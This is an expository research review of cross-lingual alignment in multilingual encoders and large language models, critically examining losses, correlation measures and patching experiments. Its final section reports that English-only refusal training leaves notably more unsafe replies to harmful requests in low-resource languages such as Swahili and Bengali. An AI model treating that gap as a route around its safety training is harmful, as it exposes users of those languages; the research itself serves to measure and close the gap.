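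The token loss pools all the words of a sentence and its translation into one set $W$ and draws a set $N$ of other words from the vocabulary. With $q$ as the vector of a query token and $e(w)$ as the embedding of word $w$,

$$\mathcal{L}_T = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(q, e(w))\big)}{\exp\big(s(q, e(w))\big) + \sum_{v \in N}\exp\big(s(q, e(v))\big)}.$$

This is a crude way to align words. Given "the dog barked" and its German translation, the loss pulls "dog" towards "Hund", but just as hard towards "barked" and "the".

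The third loss is XLM-R's original training task, predicting the hidden words at a set of positions $H$ from the rest of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_M = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \log P(w_i \mid \text{visible text}).$$

Used alone, it makes a good control, because the model reads the same sentences without any direct reward for bringing translations together.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on English examples to tag each word's part of speech and to classify sentences by topic. They tested the models in German, Spanish, Persian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Korean and Russian. In one version they updated the whole model. In the other they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top, so that fine-tuning could not alter the aligned representations. They ran the fine-tuning with three seeds but seem to have run each alignment only once.

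### Large effects only with a frozen encoder

Alignment hardly mattered under full fine-tuning. XLM-R scored 0.72 on tagging and 0.88 on classification without alignment, and no combination of losses changed either score by more than about 0.04. With a frozen encoder, XLM-R without alignment scored lower, at 0.63 on tagging and 0.72 on classification, and the choice of loss had a large effect on classification.

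The table shows changes relative to the original XLM-R, with ranges covering the four aligned language pairs. The retrieval column averages results for seven of the nine test languages, each matched with English at layer 8. Retrieval succeeds if the translation is among the five nearest sentences.

| Losses used | Retrieval with English | Classification, frozen encoder | Classification, full fine-tuning |
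|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | +0.02 | +0.10 to +0.15 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Token | −0.38 | −0.20 to −0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Masked-word | +0.01 | at most 0.04 either way | at most 0.01 either way |
| All three | 0.00 | +0.10 to +0.13 | at most 0.01 either way |

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that alignment scores don't reliably predict task performance. Their result with the token loss is poor evidence for this, because the alignment score and task accuracy both fell. The token loss was meant to align languages, but when used alone it sharply reduced retrieval, by 0.67 for Kazakh and English.

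The other rows support the conclusion better. Training with all three losses changed retrieval about as little as training with the masked-word loss alone, but of the two, only training with all three raised classification accuracy by 0.10 or more. Retrieval may have had little room to improve. German, Spanish and Russian retrieval scores didn't change at all under most combinations, probably because they were already near the maximum. The choice of layer may also matter, since the classifier uses the last layer and the retrieval scores come from layer 8.

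The gain from the sentence loss is also doubtful as evidence of better transfer. The sentence loss trains XLM-R to sum up a sentence in a single vector, which its original training never did. Better sentence vectors would help a linear classifier in any language, including English, but English is not among the test languages, so the scores can't separate better transfer from better classification. Aligning Japanese with Kazakh raised accuracy by 0.11, about as much as aligning English with Kazakh (0.10), although the classifier learned the task in English. That fits a general improvement in sentence vectors better than a closer connection to English.

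This would also explain why the gain disappears under full fine-tuning. The best frozen model reached about 0.87, just short of the 0.88 that XLM-R reaches with full fine-tuning and no alignment. When the whole model can change, English examples alone seem enough to produce useful sentence vectors.

With a frozen encoder, the sentence loss alone changed tagging accuracy by at most 0.04. All three losses together lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04 in the same models that gained at least 0.10 on classification.

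### What nearly orthogonal gradients mean

Veitsman and colleagues explain these differences by comparing gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in the space of the model's weights along which that loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the alignment loss and $g_t$ that of the task loss. A small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss by approximately

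$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_t = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_t\|\cos(g_a, g_t).$$

If the cosine is positive, a step that improves alignment also improves task performance. If it is negative, the step makes task performance worse. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the step has no effect on task performance, to a first approximation.

| Alignment losses | Cosine with classification | Cosine with tagging |
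|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.12 to 0.18 | −0.10 to −0.01 |
| Token | −0.05 to 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Masked-word | 0.03 to 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Sentence and masked-word | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

The highest cosine, 0.18, corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. In a space with 270 million dimensions, however, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.0001 of zero, so 0.12 is a substantial overlap by that standard, and "nearly orthogonal" can mislead. A more useful baseline would be the cosine between gradients from two batches of the same task, which would also be well below 1 because each batch gives a noisy estimate.

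The first row matches the accuracy results. Training a model to match sentences by meaning should help it sort them by topic, since both depend on what the whole sentence is about. A tagger has to identify whether each word is a noun or a verb, and the sentence loss does not directly reward keeping that information attached to the right token.

The other rows fit less well. Combining the sentence and masked-word losses produced cosines close to zero for classification, yet accuracy with a frozen encoder rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The masked-word loss alone produced cosines of up to 0.13 but barely changed accuracy. Across all 28 models, the correlation between gradient similarity and the change in classification accuracy with a frozen encoder is only about 0.33, based on the published figures.

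This explanation rests on an association. Veitsman and colleagues measured gradients and accuracy in the same models, but they didn't test whether changing the gradients' compatibility changed accuracy. Alignment also came before fine-tuning, so no training step optimized both losses. If the gradients are orthogonal, alignment should have no effect on the task, which could explain a lack of improvement in accuracy but not a drop.

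Research on training one model for several tasks gives further reason for caution. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting only if their cosine is negative, and found that removing the conflicting part improved learning. *Regularizing Deep Multi-Task Networks using Orthogonal Gradients* (2019) even recommends pushing task gradients towards orthogonality. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that gradient conflicts didn't correlate well with performance.

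### Earlier attempts to align encoders

The disappointing effect under full fine-tuning was not new. Several early studies had reported that explicit alignment improved transfer, often from one training run on one task. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, repeated the comparison with five seeds, four tasks and up to a million sentence pairs per language. These are their results for a contrastive loss on matching words, averaged over nine languages including English:

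| Model | Inference | Named entities | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, aligned | 70.4 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 53.3 |
| XLM-R base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R base, aligned | 76.1 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

Alignment slightly improved mBERT's tagging and parsing. The effects of alignment on XLM-R were all smaller than the variation between random seeds, while moving to the larger XLM-R improved results on every task.

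If aligning a model does so little, one might suspect that alignment and transfer are unrelated. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, found the opposite. They took four encoders of different sizes and fine-tuned each in English with five seeds, then tested them in Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. To score transfer, they used the relative drop from English,

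$$\text{transfer} = \frac{m_{\text{target}} - m_{\text{English}}}{m_{\text{English}}},$$

where $m$ is accuracy or a similar measure. For alignment, they checked how often a word's nearest neighbour was its translation, with competitors from both languages. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.70 and 0.92, depending on the task, the layer, and whether they measured alignment before or after fine-tuning.

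The 100 data points behind these correlations are 20 combinations of model and language, each run with five seeds. Gaschi and colleagues observed that, among runs with the same model and language, differences between seeds weakened the relationship. So the correlations mostly reflect differences in how good the models are and how easy the languages are.

The effect of deliberate alignment depended heavily on the starting model. It raised DistilmBERT, a small encoder, from 51.0% to 66.8% on Arabic tagging, above the large XLM-R's 65.1%. But aligning XLM-R base before fine-tuning lowered its score on natural language inference from 74.0% to 72.7%.

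Gaschi and colleagues also trained on both objectives at once. On the inference task, this worked better than training on them in sequence for all three models they aligned, and XLM-R base scored 74.6%. If conflicting gradients were the main obstacle, joint training should have done worse, because both losses then act on the weights at the same time.

### How a strong correlation and a failed intervention can both be true

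Suppose $D$ measures how well pretraining prepared a model for a language, which depends on how much text it had and how closely the language resembles English. Let alignment $A$ and transfer $T$ both depend on it:

$$A = aD + e, \qquad T = bD + cA + u,$$

where $e$ and $u$ stand for everything else that affects each. Alignment training raises $e$, so it improves transfer only through $c$. If $c$ is zero and $D$ has a correlation of 0.9 with both $A$ and $T$, and $e$ and $u$ are unrelated, then alignment and transfer still correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. That is in the middle of Gaschi and colleagues' range, though aligning such a model would achieve nothing.

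An intervention can also fail when $c$ is positive, if the training damages something else and so lowers $u$. *AlignFreeze* (Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this. Aligning XLM-R raised tagging accuracy from 80.9% to 81.3% but lowered inference accuracy from 73.9% to 73.2%, with clear losses in 8 of 12 languages. Freezing the lower half of the layers during alignment raised tagging to 81.7% and brought inference back up to 73.6%. Freezing the upper half instead gave 80.9% on tagging and 72.9% on inference. The lower layers hold much of the basic grammatical information, and alignment training may overwrite some of it. Such damage can't fully explain the losses, because question answering fell by about two points whether or not those layers were frozen.

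The value of $c$ may also differ between languages, with large benefits where alignment is poor and none where it is already good. In *Rethinking what Matters*, Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) aligned mBERT and XLM-R using parallel text in 65 languages and a sentence loss much like the one in Veitsman and colleagues' experiment. XLM-R's average over tagging, named entities and inference rose from 58.6 to 61.9, even with full fine-tuning. Languages with little data improved, with gains of up to 10 points for those missing from pretraining, while languages with plenty of data lost slightly. All nine of Veitsman and colleagues' test languages were in XLM-R's pretraining data, which may be why their experiment showed so little change.

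Some of the 10-point gain could come from training on text in a new language, as with the Hindi triples that Mazumder and colleagues used. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that performance on inference improved in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas that were in neither the pretraining data nor the alignment data, so exposure to those languages can't explain that improvement. Training on the same parallel text without the alignment loss, as Veitsman and colleagues did with their masked-word control, would show how much of the gain comes from alignment.

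### A shared representation without shared outputs

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, removed the differences between real languages by training small GPT-style models on move sequences from the board game Othello, written in artificial languages that give the same moves different names. The "meaning" of a sequence is the state of the board, which is the same in every language.

Alignment was measured with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of each board square from the model's internal vectors. The probe was trained on one language and applied to another. In models trained on two languages with no tokens in common, it identified 53% of the squares correctly in the second language. When the languages shared four move names, it identified 97%.

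For the transfer test, they pretrained models only on games that began with the same three moves, which left the models room to improve. They then fine-tuned the models on unrestricted games in one language. Even when the representations were well aligned, move prediction in the other language got worse.

Transfer appeared when the researchers gave the model moves in either language but had it predict the next move in one shared set of tokens. Alignment was again high, at about 90% for the simplest pair of languages, and fine-tuning in one language now improved the other equally. The benefit was weaker with more complicated languages. The earlier attempt probably failed because fine-tuning taught the model to connect board states with the first language's move names, while the second language's names had separate output vectors that received no such training.

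Hua and colleagues point out that natural language has no obvious equivalent of a common next token, and their languages had fewer than 180 tokens each. Their result also doesn't explain the weak effects in encoders. A tagger or topic classifier already has shared outputs, because "noun" and "sports" are the same labels whether the input is English or Kazakh. A model that generates its answers as text is closer to the failed Othello case, since it may represent a Kazakh question the same way as an English one and still have to produce the answer in Kazakh.

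## Whether alignment predicts performance in large language models

Well-aligned languages tend to transfer well, but Veitsman and colleagues found that deliberately aligning XLM-R did little for transfer when fine-tuning could change the whole model. Researchers have encountered the same discrepancy in large decoders. Some correlate alignment with performance across languages, some compare individual test questions within a language, and others change a model's representations and measure the effect on its answers.

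### Comparing languages

Kargaran and colleagues designed MEXA to predict how well a model trained mostly on English will do in other languages. They tested it on nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Within each model, they correlated each language's MEXA scores with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. Belebele covered 116 languages, and machine-translated versions of MMLU and the science test ARC covered just over 30. The correlation averaged 0.93 when they computed MEXA on FLORES sentences and 0.88 when they used Bible verses. Plain cosine similarity between translations predicted accuracy less well. In Gemma 1, its correlation with Belebele accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MEXA.

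To predict the accuracy itself, one also needs to know how well the model does in English. Llama 2 is better aligned than OLMo 1.7 but does worse on Belebele in other languages (30% against 36%), because it gets only 48% right in English and OLMo gets 77%. Kargaran and colleagues therefore multiply a language's MEXA score $M$ by English accuracy $E$. With four options per question, they suggest

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}ME$$

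as an ideal line. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted slopes were between 0.57 and 0.68. The ideal line has a flaw, since a perfectly aligned language ought to match English, but with $M = 1$ and $E = 0.6$ the formula predicts 0.70. The line $\tfrac{1}{4} + M(E - \tfrac{1}{4})$ would give 0.60.

Huang, Ye and colleagues tried to improve on MEXA by recording which of a model's neurons are active. Their score, NeuronXA, counts a neuron as 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, then follows the rest of MEXA's calculation. With tokens weighted by position, NeuronXA correlated with the same three benchmarks at 0.96 and MEXA at 0.90, averaged over nine models. With plain averages over tokens, both scores correlated at 0.94, so NeuronXA's advantage depends on how tokens are pooled.

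Huang, Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on XNLI in one language and tested them in others. With position weights, NeuronXA's scores correlated with the results at 0.93 and MEXA's at 0.84. The correlations were lower on a test of whether a model knows the same facts in different languages, at 0.77 for NeuronXA and 0.75 for MEXA.

The correlations were lower still on a task that requires writing. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on slot filling, in which a model picks details such as the time and place out of a request and writes them in a fixed format. They trained in five languages and tested in 25 others. Retrieval accuracy in the middle layers, measured before fine-tuning, correlated with the test scores at 0.56 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen. A correlation of 0.56 accounts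 for only 31% of the variation between languages, compared with 86% for a correlation of 0.93.

### Training data as a common cause

These correlations could be high even if alignment did nothing for performance, since languages with more training text tend to do well on both alignment and benchmarks. A partial correlation estimates what is left after accounting for the amount of text. Let $r_{AT}$ be the correlation between alignment and performance, and $r_{AD}$ and $r_{TD}$ the correlations of each with the amount of training data. Then

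$$r_{AT \cdot D} = \frac{r_{AT} - r_{AD}\,r_{TD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AD}^2)(1 - r_{TD}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the correlation between alignment and performance, $r_{AT}$, is 0.90. If the amount of training text in a language also correlates at 0.90 with both, the partial correlation controlling for text is 0.47. If it correlates at 0.95 with both, the partial correlation is about zero. So a small change in these correlations determines whether MEXA adds any information about performance beyond the amount of training text. The calculation is hard to do properly because few developers publish the amount of text per language, but a language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, would be a usable stand-in.

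Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that more training data alone can raise alignment. In their single-language models, the gap in CKA between matched and shuffled sentences widened as the training text grew towards 1,000 megabytes per model.

MEXA's record of predicting performance also depends on including languages that the models handle badly. Kargaran and colleagues say that a benchmark of only about ten languages, most of them well resourced, would not support their claims, because MEXA scores would be high for every language. The score would therefore be of little use for comparing well-resourced languages such as French and German.

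*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* tested six models with up to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks in up to 18 languages. Each model was given four worked examples in one language and then answered a question in another. CKA between the two languages correlated with accuracy much more strongly than grammatical or historical similarity did, though the strength of the correlation varied between tasks and models.

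But accuracy in this experiment seems to depend mostly on the language of the question. The study reports a correlation of −0.93 between how well a language serves as a source of examples and how well the models answer questions in it, and concludes that strong target languages make weak sources. The way it scores sources could produce this result by itself. A language's score as a source is the average accuracy in all the *other* languages. Suppose the examples make no difference at all and accuracy in language $t$ is always $a_t$. With $n$ languages, the source score of language $L$ is

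$$\frac{\left(\sum_t a_t\right) - a_L}{n-1},$$

which falls in a straight line as $a_L$ rises, for a correlation of exactly −1. English looks like a poor source because its average leaves out English, the easiest target.

If the target language matters this much, targets with a lot of training text could also produce the correlation with CKA, since they have high accuracy and are probably well aligned with most sources. Grammatical similarity isn't linked to the amount of training text in this way, which may be why it predicted so little. A better test would hold the target fixed, for example at Swahili, and check whether better-aligned sources give better answers.

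### Comparing questions within one language

Ravisankar and colleagues held both the model and the language fixed. They took questions that the model answered correctly in English and divided them into successes, which it also got right in the other language, and failures, which it got wrong. If alignment matters, the successes should be better aligned with English. The total amount of Italian training text, for example, can't explain a gap between two groups of Italian questions, because it is the same for both.

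Their main measure is the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI). One test item is a story about a medical student who fails an exam by one point and keeps studying hard, and the model has to choose between an ending in which she gives up and one in which she later passes. Let $x_i$ be the vector at the last token of the English story with ending $i$, and $y_i$ the same for Hindi. The item counts as aligned if

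$$\cos(x_i, y_i) > \cos(x_i, y_j) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } j \neq i.$$

A stricter version of DALI also requires translations to be closer to each other than the two endings are within one language, much like strong alignment. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong ending in Hindi even though the item counted as aligned under DALI, and the strict version correctly marked it as not aligned. The two tests often disagree in this way. At layer 14, 93% of the Hindi stories passed the basic test and 65% passed the strict one.

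Ravisankar and colleagues also applied MEXA to the questions themselves and ran all three measures on 11 combinations of language and benchmark. The successes were better aligned in 30 of the 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The three measures use the same questions, so the 33 comparisons are not independent.

Few differences were significant, partly because the groups were small. Of 900 Belebele questions, Llama answered 723 correctly in English. It got 148 of those wrong in Italian and the other 575 right. If about half the questions in each group are aligned, the gap between the groups' aligned shares must be nearly 8 percentage points to be significant.

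Even if a gap of that size is real, alignment would barely help predict the result on a single question. If 70% of the Italian successes and 60% of the failures are aligned, Llama has an 82% chance of transferring its correct English answer to Italian when the question is aligned and a 74% chance when it isn't, so success is the better guess in both cases.

Topic could also account for some of the gap. Llama's training data probably contains more Italian text about football than about soil chemistry, so a football question may be both better aligned and easier to answer in Italian. The amount of training data would then be a confound again, this time between topics within a language.

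### Replacing an Italian vector with an English one

To test for causation, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of one computation into another. They presented each question with lettered options, using the same Latin letters in every language, and worked with the questions that Llama got right only in English. For an Italian question, the procedure goes as follows:

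1. Run the English version and save the vector at one position near the end of the prompt, at a chosen layer.
2. Run the Italian version up to the same layer and put the English vector in place of the Italian one at the same position.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the correct letter now gets the highest score.
4. Repeat for every layer.

An English vector might encode only the answer letter, such as "B", which would correct the Italian answer without transferring any meaning. To control for this, the researchers patched in a vector from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter.

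At layer 14 of 32, patching the next-to-last token corrected 68.9% of the 148 Italian failures. The control corrected about 28%, so using the matching question added 41.2 points. Patches at earlier layers did little, probably because that position did not yet represent the question's meaning. Patches in the last layers lost their effect because the information determining the answer had already moved to the final token. Patching the final token corrected more failures at later layers, reaching nearly 100% at the last layer, where the English answer simply overwrites the Italian one.

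This is good evidence that the middle layers hold something about a question that works in both languages, but weaker evidence that misalignment caused the errors. The model may have partly worked out the answer by layer 14 of the English run, in which case the vector would carry the content of the right option as well as the meaning of the question. The control rules out an effect from the option's letter, but not from its content. Ravisankar and colleagues call for work that separates shared meaning from producing the answer.

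The excluded questions could help. Llama got 624 Belebele questions right in Italian, so by subtraction it got 49 of those wrong in English. If patching in English vectors makes those Italian answers wrong, the patch carries over the model's English answer whether or not it is correct. Patching from French or German versions that Llama answered correctly would also show whether the effect is specific to English.

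### Adding an alignment loss during fine-tuning

Patching requires an English translation of every question, so it is useful for diagnosis but not for building a better model. Liu and Niehues instead changed the weights of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They alternated steps of fine-tuning on a task with steps that used a contrastive loss on translations. This loss is much like Veitsman and colleagues' sentence loss but is applied at the middle layer. Alternating avoids adding two gradients that may conflict, and it worked better in their trials than combining the losses.

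For slot filling, they fine-tuned on Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish and tested on 15 other languages. They aligned five of those 15 (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog) with English. A few hundred sentence pairs were enough for the lower-resource languages. For translation, they aligned the languages in the training data. The table compares fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning plus the alignment loss. The retrieval figures are averages over layers and language pairs. Those for translation may be inflated because the translation training data overlap with the retrieval test.

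| Model and task | Retrieval | Fine-tuned languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, slot filling (F1) | 39.4 → 73.2 | 76.6 → 77.0 | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen, slot filling (F1) | 20.9 → 20.5 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 53.5 → 55.3 |
| Llama, translation (COMET) | 55.3 → 84.5 | 81.5 → 81.5 | into English 82.8 → 83.0, from English 79.6 → 80.7 |
| Qwen, translation (COMET) | 38.8 → 75.6 | 78.4 → 77.6 | into English 82.7 → 82.7, from English 76.9 → 76.9 |

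The gains in retrieval don't match the gains in performance. Qwen's slot filling improved the most in new languages, but its retrieval did not improve. In the translation experiment, its retrieval nearly doubled, but its translations did not improve as measured by COMET, and they got slightly worse in the fine-tuned languages. If closer representations caused the better slot filling, Qwen's average retrieval accuracy did not reflect the change, perhaps because accuracy started at 0% in many of its low-resource languages.

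Most of the benefit went to the five aligned languages, which gained 3.8 points in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen. The ten languages outside the alignment loss gained about 0.4 in Llama and, going by the published averages, 0.3 in Qwen. These effects are small, and the main results include no measure of variation between runs.

Part of the gain could come from exposure to new text, as in some of the encoder studies, because Liu and Niehues did not train a model on the same Welsh and Swahili sentences without the alignment loss. When they instead aligned Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, which were already in the fine-tuning data, those languages gained only 0.7 points. The gain may have been smaller because alignment training helps most in languages that are poorly aligned to begin with, as Nguyen and colleagues found in encoders, or because new text helps most in languages the model hardly knows.

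On a harder task, extracting names from longer passages and writing them out as structured data, the aligned languages (Danish and Swedish) gained one point. The languages used for fine-tuning lost one point, mainly because Chinese fell by 2.2 points. Liu and Niehues suspect that compressing a whole sentence into one vector interferes with handling long text.

Another approach is to protect the alignment a model already has. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems in English and tested it in ten other languages. Average accuracy was 20.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.7% when they froze the first 12 layers, along with the input and output vectors. Freezing helped most in the languages the model knew least. In Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, average accuracy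 rose from 7.3% to 19.7%, while in French, German, Russian and Spanish it rose from 32.8% to 35.3%.

Wilie and colleagues report that freezing early layers also kept the languages as intermixed as they were before fine-tuning. But their score counts how many different languages appear among a sentence's nearest neighbours, whether or not those neighbours are translations of it. Freezing early layers also preserves everything else in them, including the ability to read Bengali. The researchers acknowledge that their score does not predict transfer.

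### Facts that a model has to write out

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks in which a model picks a letter or label. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment scores based on vectors correlate only loosely with performance, particularly when a model generates text. The paper doesn't test this claim but cites Kargaran and colleagues, who tested no generation tasks and list that as a limitation.

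*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* provides the best evidence that alignment is a weak predictor of how well models generate text. It measured how often models reply entirely in the requested language, and alignment, as measured by CKA, never correlated with this above 0.3. However, answering in the wrong language is only one way for generation to fail, and a well-aligned model might even be more prone to it.

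Liu and colleagues measure alignment by behaviour. They asked 12 models to recall 2,619 facts in 17 languages, such as the capital of France, and separately to translate the names involved. For each of the 136 pairs of languages, they defined consistency as

$$\text{CO} = \frac{\text{facts recalled correctly in both languages}}{\text{facts recalled correctly in at least one}}.$$

In every model, consistency correlated at more than 0.7 with how well the model translated the subject of the fact (e.g. France) and at more than 0.5 with how well it translated the answer (e.g. Paris). The second correlation arises partly because recalling a fact in Japanese and translating its answer into Japanese both require writing the same Japanese name.

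The results for single facts are less informative than they look. Liu and colleagues count a fact as aligned if the model can translate either name in either direction. They report that over 99% of consistent facts are aligned in the most multilingual models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, only 60% of facts are consistent, while about 99% are aligned, so aligned facts would make up nearly all the consistent ones even if alignment had no effect. Fewer than 10% of the non-aligned facts were consistent, but a model that can't write a name when given its translation is unlikely to produce it from memory.

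The researchers then code-switched the prompts by adding English names. In a Japanese question, for example, they either replaced フランス with "France" or kept フランス and added "(France)" after it. In OLMo 2 13B, which learned mostly from English, average recall rose from 43% to 54% when they replaced the name and 56% when they added the English one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 71% to 75% and 76%, respectively. Adding the English name gave higher recall than replacing the original in all 12 models, the reverse of what Wang, Li and colleagues found when they trained on such text. The two results are compatible because a clue that helps a model answer a question can also leave a model in training with less to learn.

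Liu and colleagues say that the English names improve the alignment of representations. As evidence, they converted the vectors at each layer into predictions of the next word and found that the correct answer ranked higher in several languages. But the answer would also rank higher if the model became more likely to recall it for some other reason. Comparing the vectors of the Japanese and English questions directly would be a better test.

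### What alignment can predict

Alignment predicts which languages a model will handle well in multiple-choice tests, provided the languages range from well to poorly resourced, but it is much worse at predicting whether the model will get a particular question right. The choice of layer hardly matters for ranking languages. With FLORES sentences, MEXA correlated with the benchmarks at 0.93 when Kargaran and colleagues averaged it over layers and at 0.90 when they took the best layer. This would be expected if the score mostly reflects how well the model knows a language, since that should show throughout the network.

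The effect of interventions depends much more on the layer. Patches began to work around the middle of Llama. Liu and Niehues' alignment loss lowered slot-filling scores in new languages from 60.2 to 58.0 when they applied it at layer 8, but raised them to 61.7 at layer 16 and 62.0 at layer 32, the top layer. So the middle layers are a reasonable place to align a model, but the top layer did just as well on average, though its gains varied more between languages.

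Alignment may also have a drawback that these tests can't detect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) cites evidence that stronger alignment can remove information specific to a language or culture. Ravisankar and colleagues' benchmarks consist of questions that people translated from English, so a model could lose knowledge of Thai customs without scoring lower.

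For generated text, the evidence is limited and mixed. Alignment only weakly predicts whether a model will reply in the right language, and predicts slot filling only somewhat better. But sentence retrieval predicts how much training against toxic output in English carries over to other languages, perhaps because avoiding toxic output depends more on recognising what a text means than on finding particular words in the other language.

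## Whether alignment predicts the spread of refusal and detoxification

Safety training in English protects users of other languages only if it transfers to their languages. Detoxification trains a model not to write insults, threats and other toxic text. Researchers have tested whether representational alignment predicts how well detoxification spreads across languages, but the evidence on refusal is less direct.

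### Detoxification in English and 16 other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original model, $x$ the prompt, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ the preferred and rejected continuations. The loss is

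$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stick to the original.

The researchers then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over languages. For the four models with a published figure, the last column gives the correlation between a language's retrieval accuracy with English and its percentage fall in toxicity.

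| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Correlation with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.73 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.59 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | – |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | – |

English training clearly reduced toxicity in other languages. The effect was smaller in the larger models, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would. The text also became somewhat less fluent. In mGPT, perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7, though some rise is natural when a model stops continuing toxic prompts with more toxic text.

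Li and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy on 200 of the toxic prompts and averaged it over all layers. The correlations mean that retrieval accuracy accounts for 35% to 61% of the variation between languages. These figures are imprecise because there are so few languages. A standard 95% confidence interval for mGPT's correlation of 0.73 is about 0.4 to 0.9.

The amount of training text could again be a common cause. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Romance and Germanic languages had both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. The scoring could also contribute, because if Perspective gives harmless Korean higher toxicity scores than harmless Spanish, the percentage fall in Korean will look smaller even if the model stops being toxic in both.

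Li and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. A neuron in mGPT computes an activation

$$a = f(w \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a token's vector, $w$ the neuron's weights and $f$ a fixed function. When $a$ is large, the neuron makes certain next words more likely. Using English data, the researchers picked out 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons as sources of toxicity. Several of these neurons favour sexual or abusive words in many languages at once, although at least a dozen have no obvious toxic theme. Turning all 36 down cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and English DPO training reduced their activity in every language.

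This is a good reason to expect alignment to matter. If a Spanish token's vector is close to its English counterpart, $w \cdot x$ will be similar for both, so training that lowers the neuron's activation in English should also lower it in Spanish. But the neuron would respond the same way to both vectors as long as they were similar in the direction of $w$, even if they differed greatly in directions orthogonal to it.

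### Refusal training in English

Studies before 2024 found that refusal training spreads poorly from English to other languages, and later results on newer models partly support this. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO on 2,835 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe reply. They tested it on MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in ten languages. The share of unsafe replies fell by about 60% in English (from 7.3% to 2.9%) and Chinese (from 4.8% to 1.9%), but by 46% in Bengali (from 33.0% to 17.8%) and only 19% in Swahili (from 30.8% to 25.1%).

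Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared training mixes for 12 European languages. According to the project page of NASK, a Polish research institute, models trained only on English refusals, especially a 70-billion-parameter Llama, gave notably more harmful replies in low-resource languages. A balanced mix of all 12 languages worked best. The amount of training data may explain part of this, since the English-only set had 2,889 examples and a six-language set had six times as many.

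Detoxification appeared to spread more easily than refusal, but the studies tested different languages. Perspective supports only languages with a fair amount of data, so the detoxification results leave out languages like Swahili, to which refusal training spread least. Detoxification may still spread more easily, because a model can avoid toxic text just by making certain words less likely, whereas to refuse, it has to detect that a request is harmful and then write a different kind of reply.

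### The refusal direction

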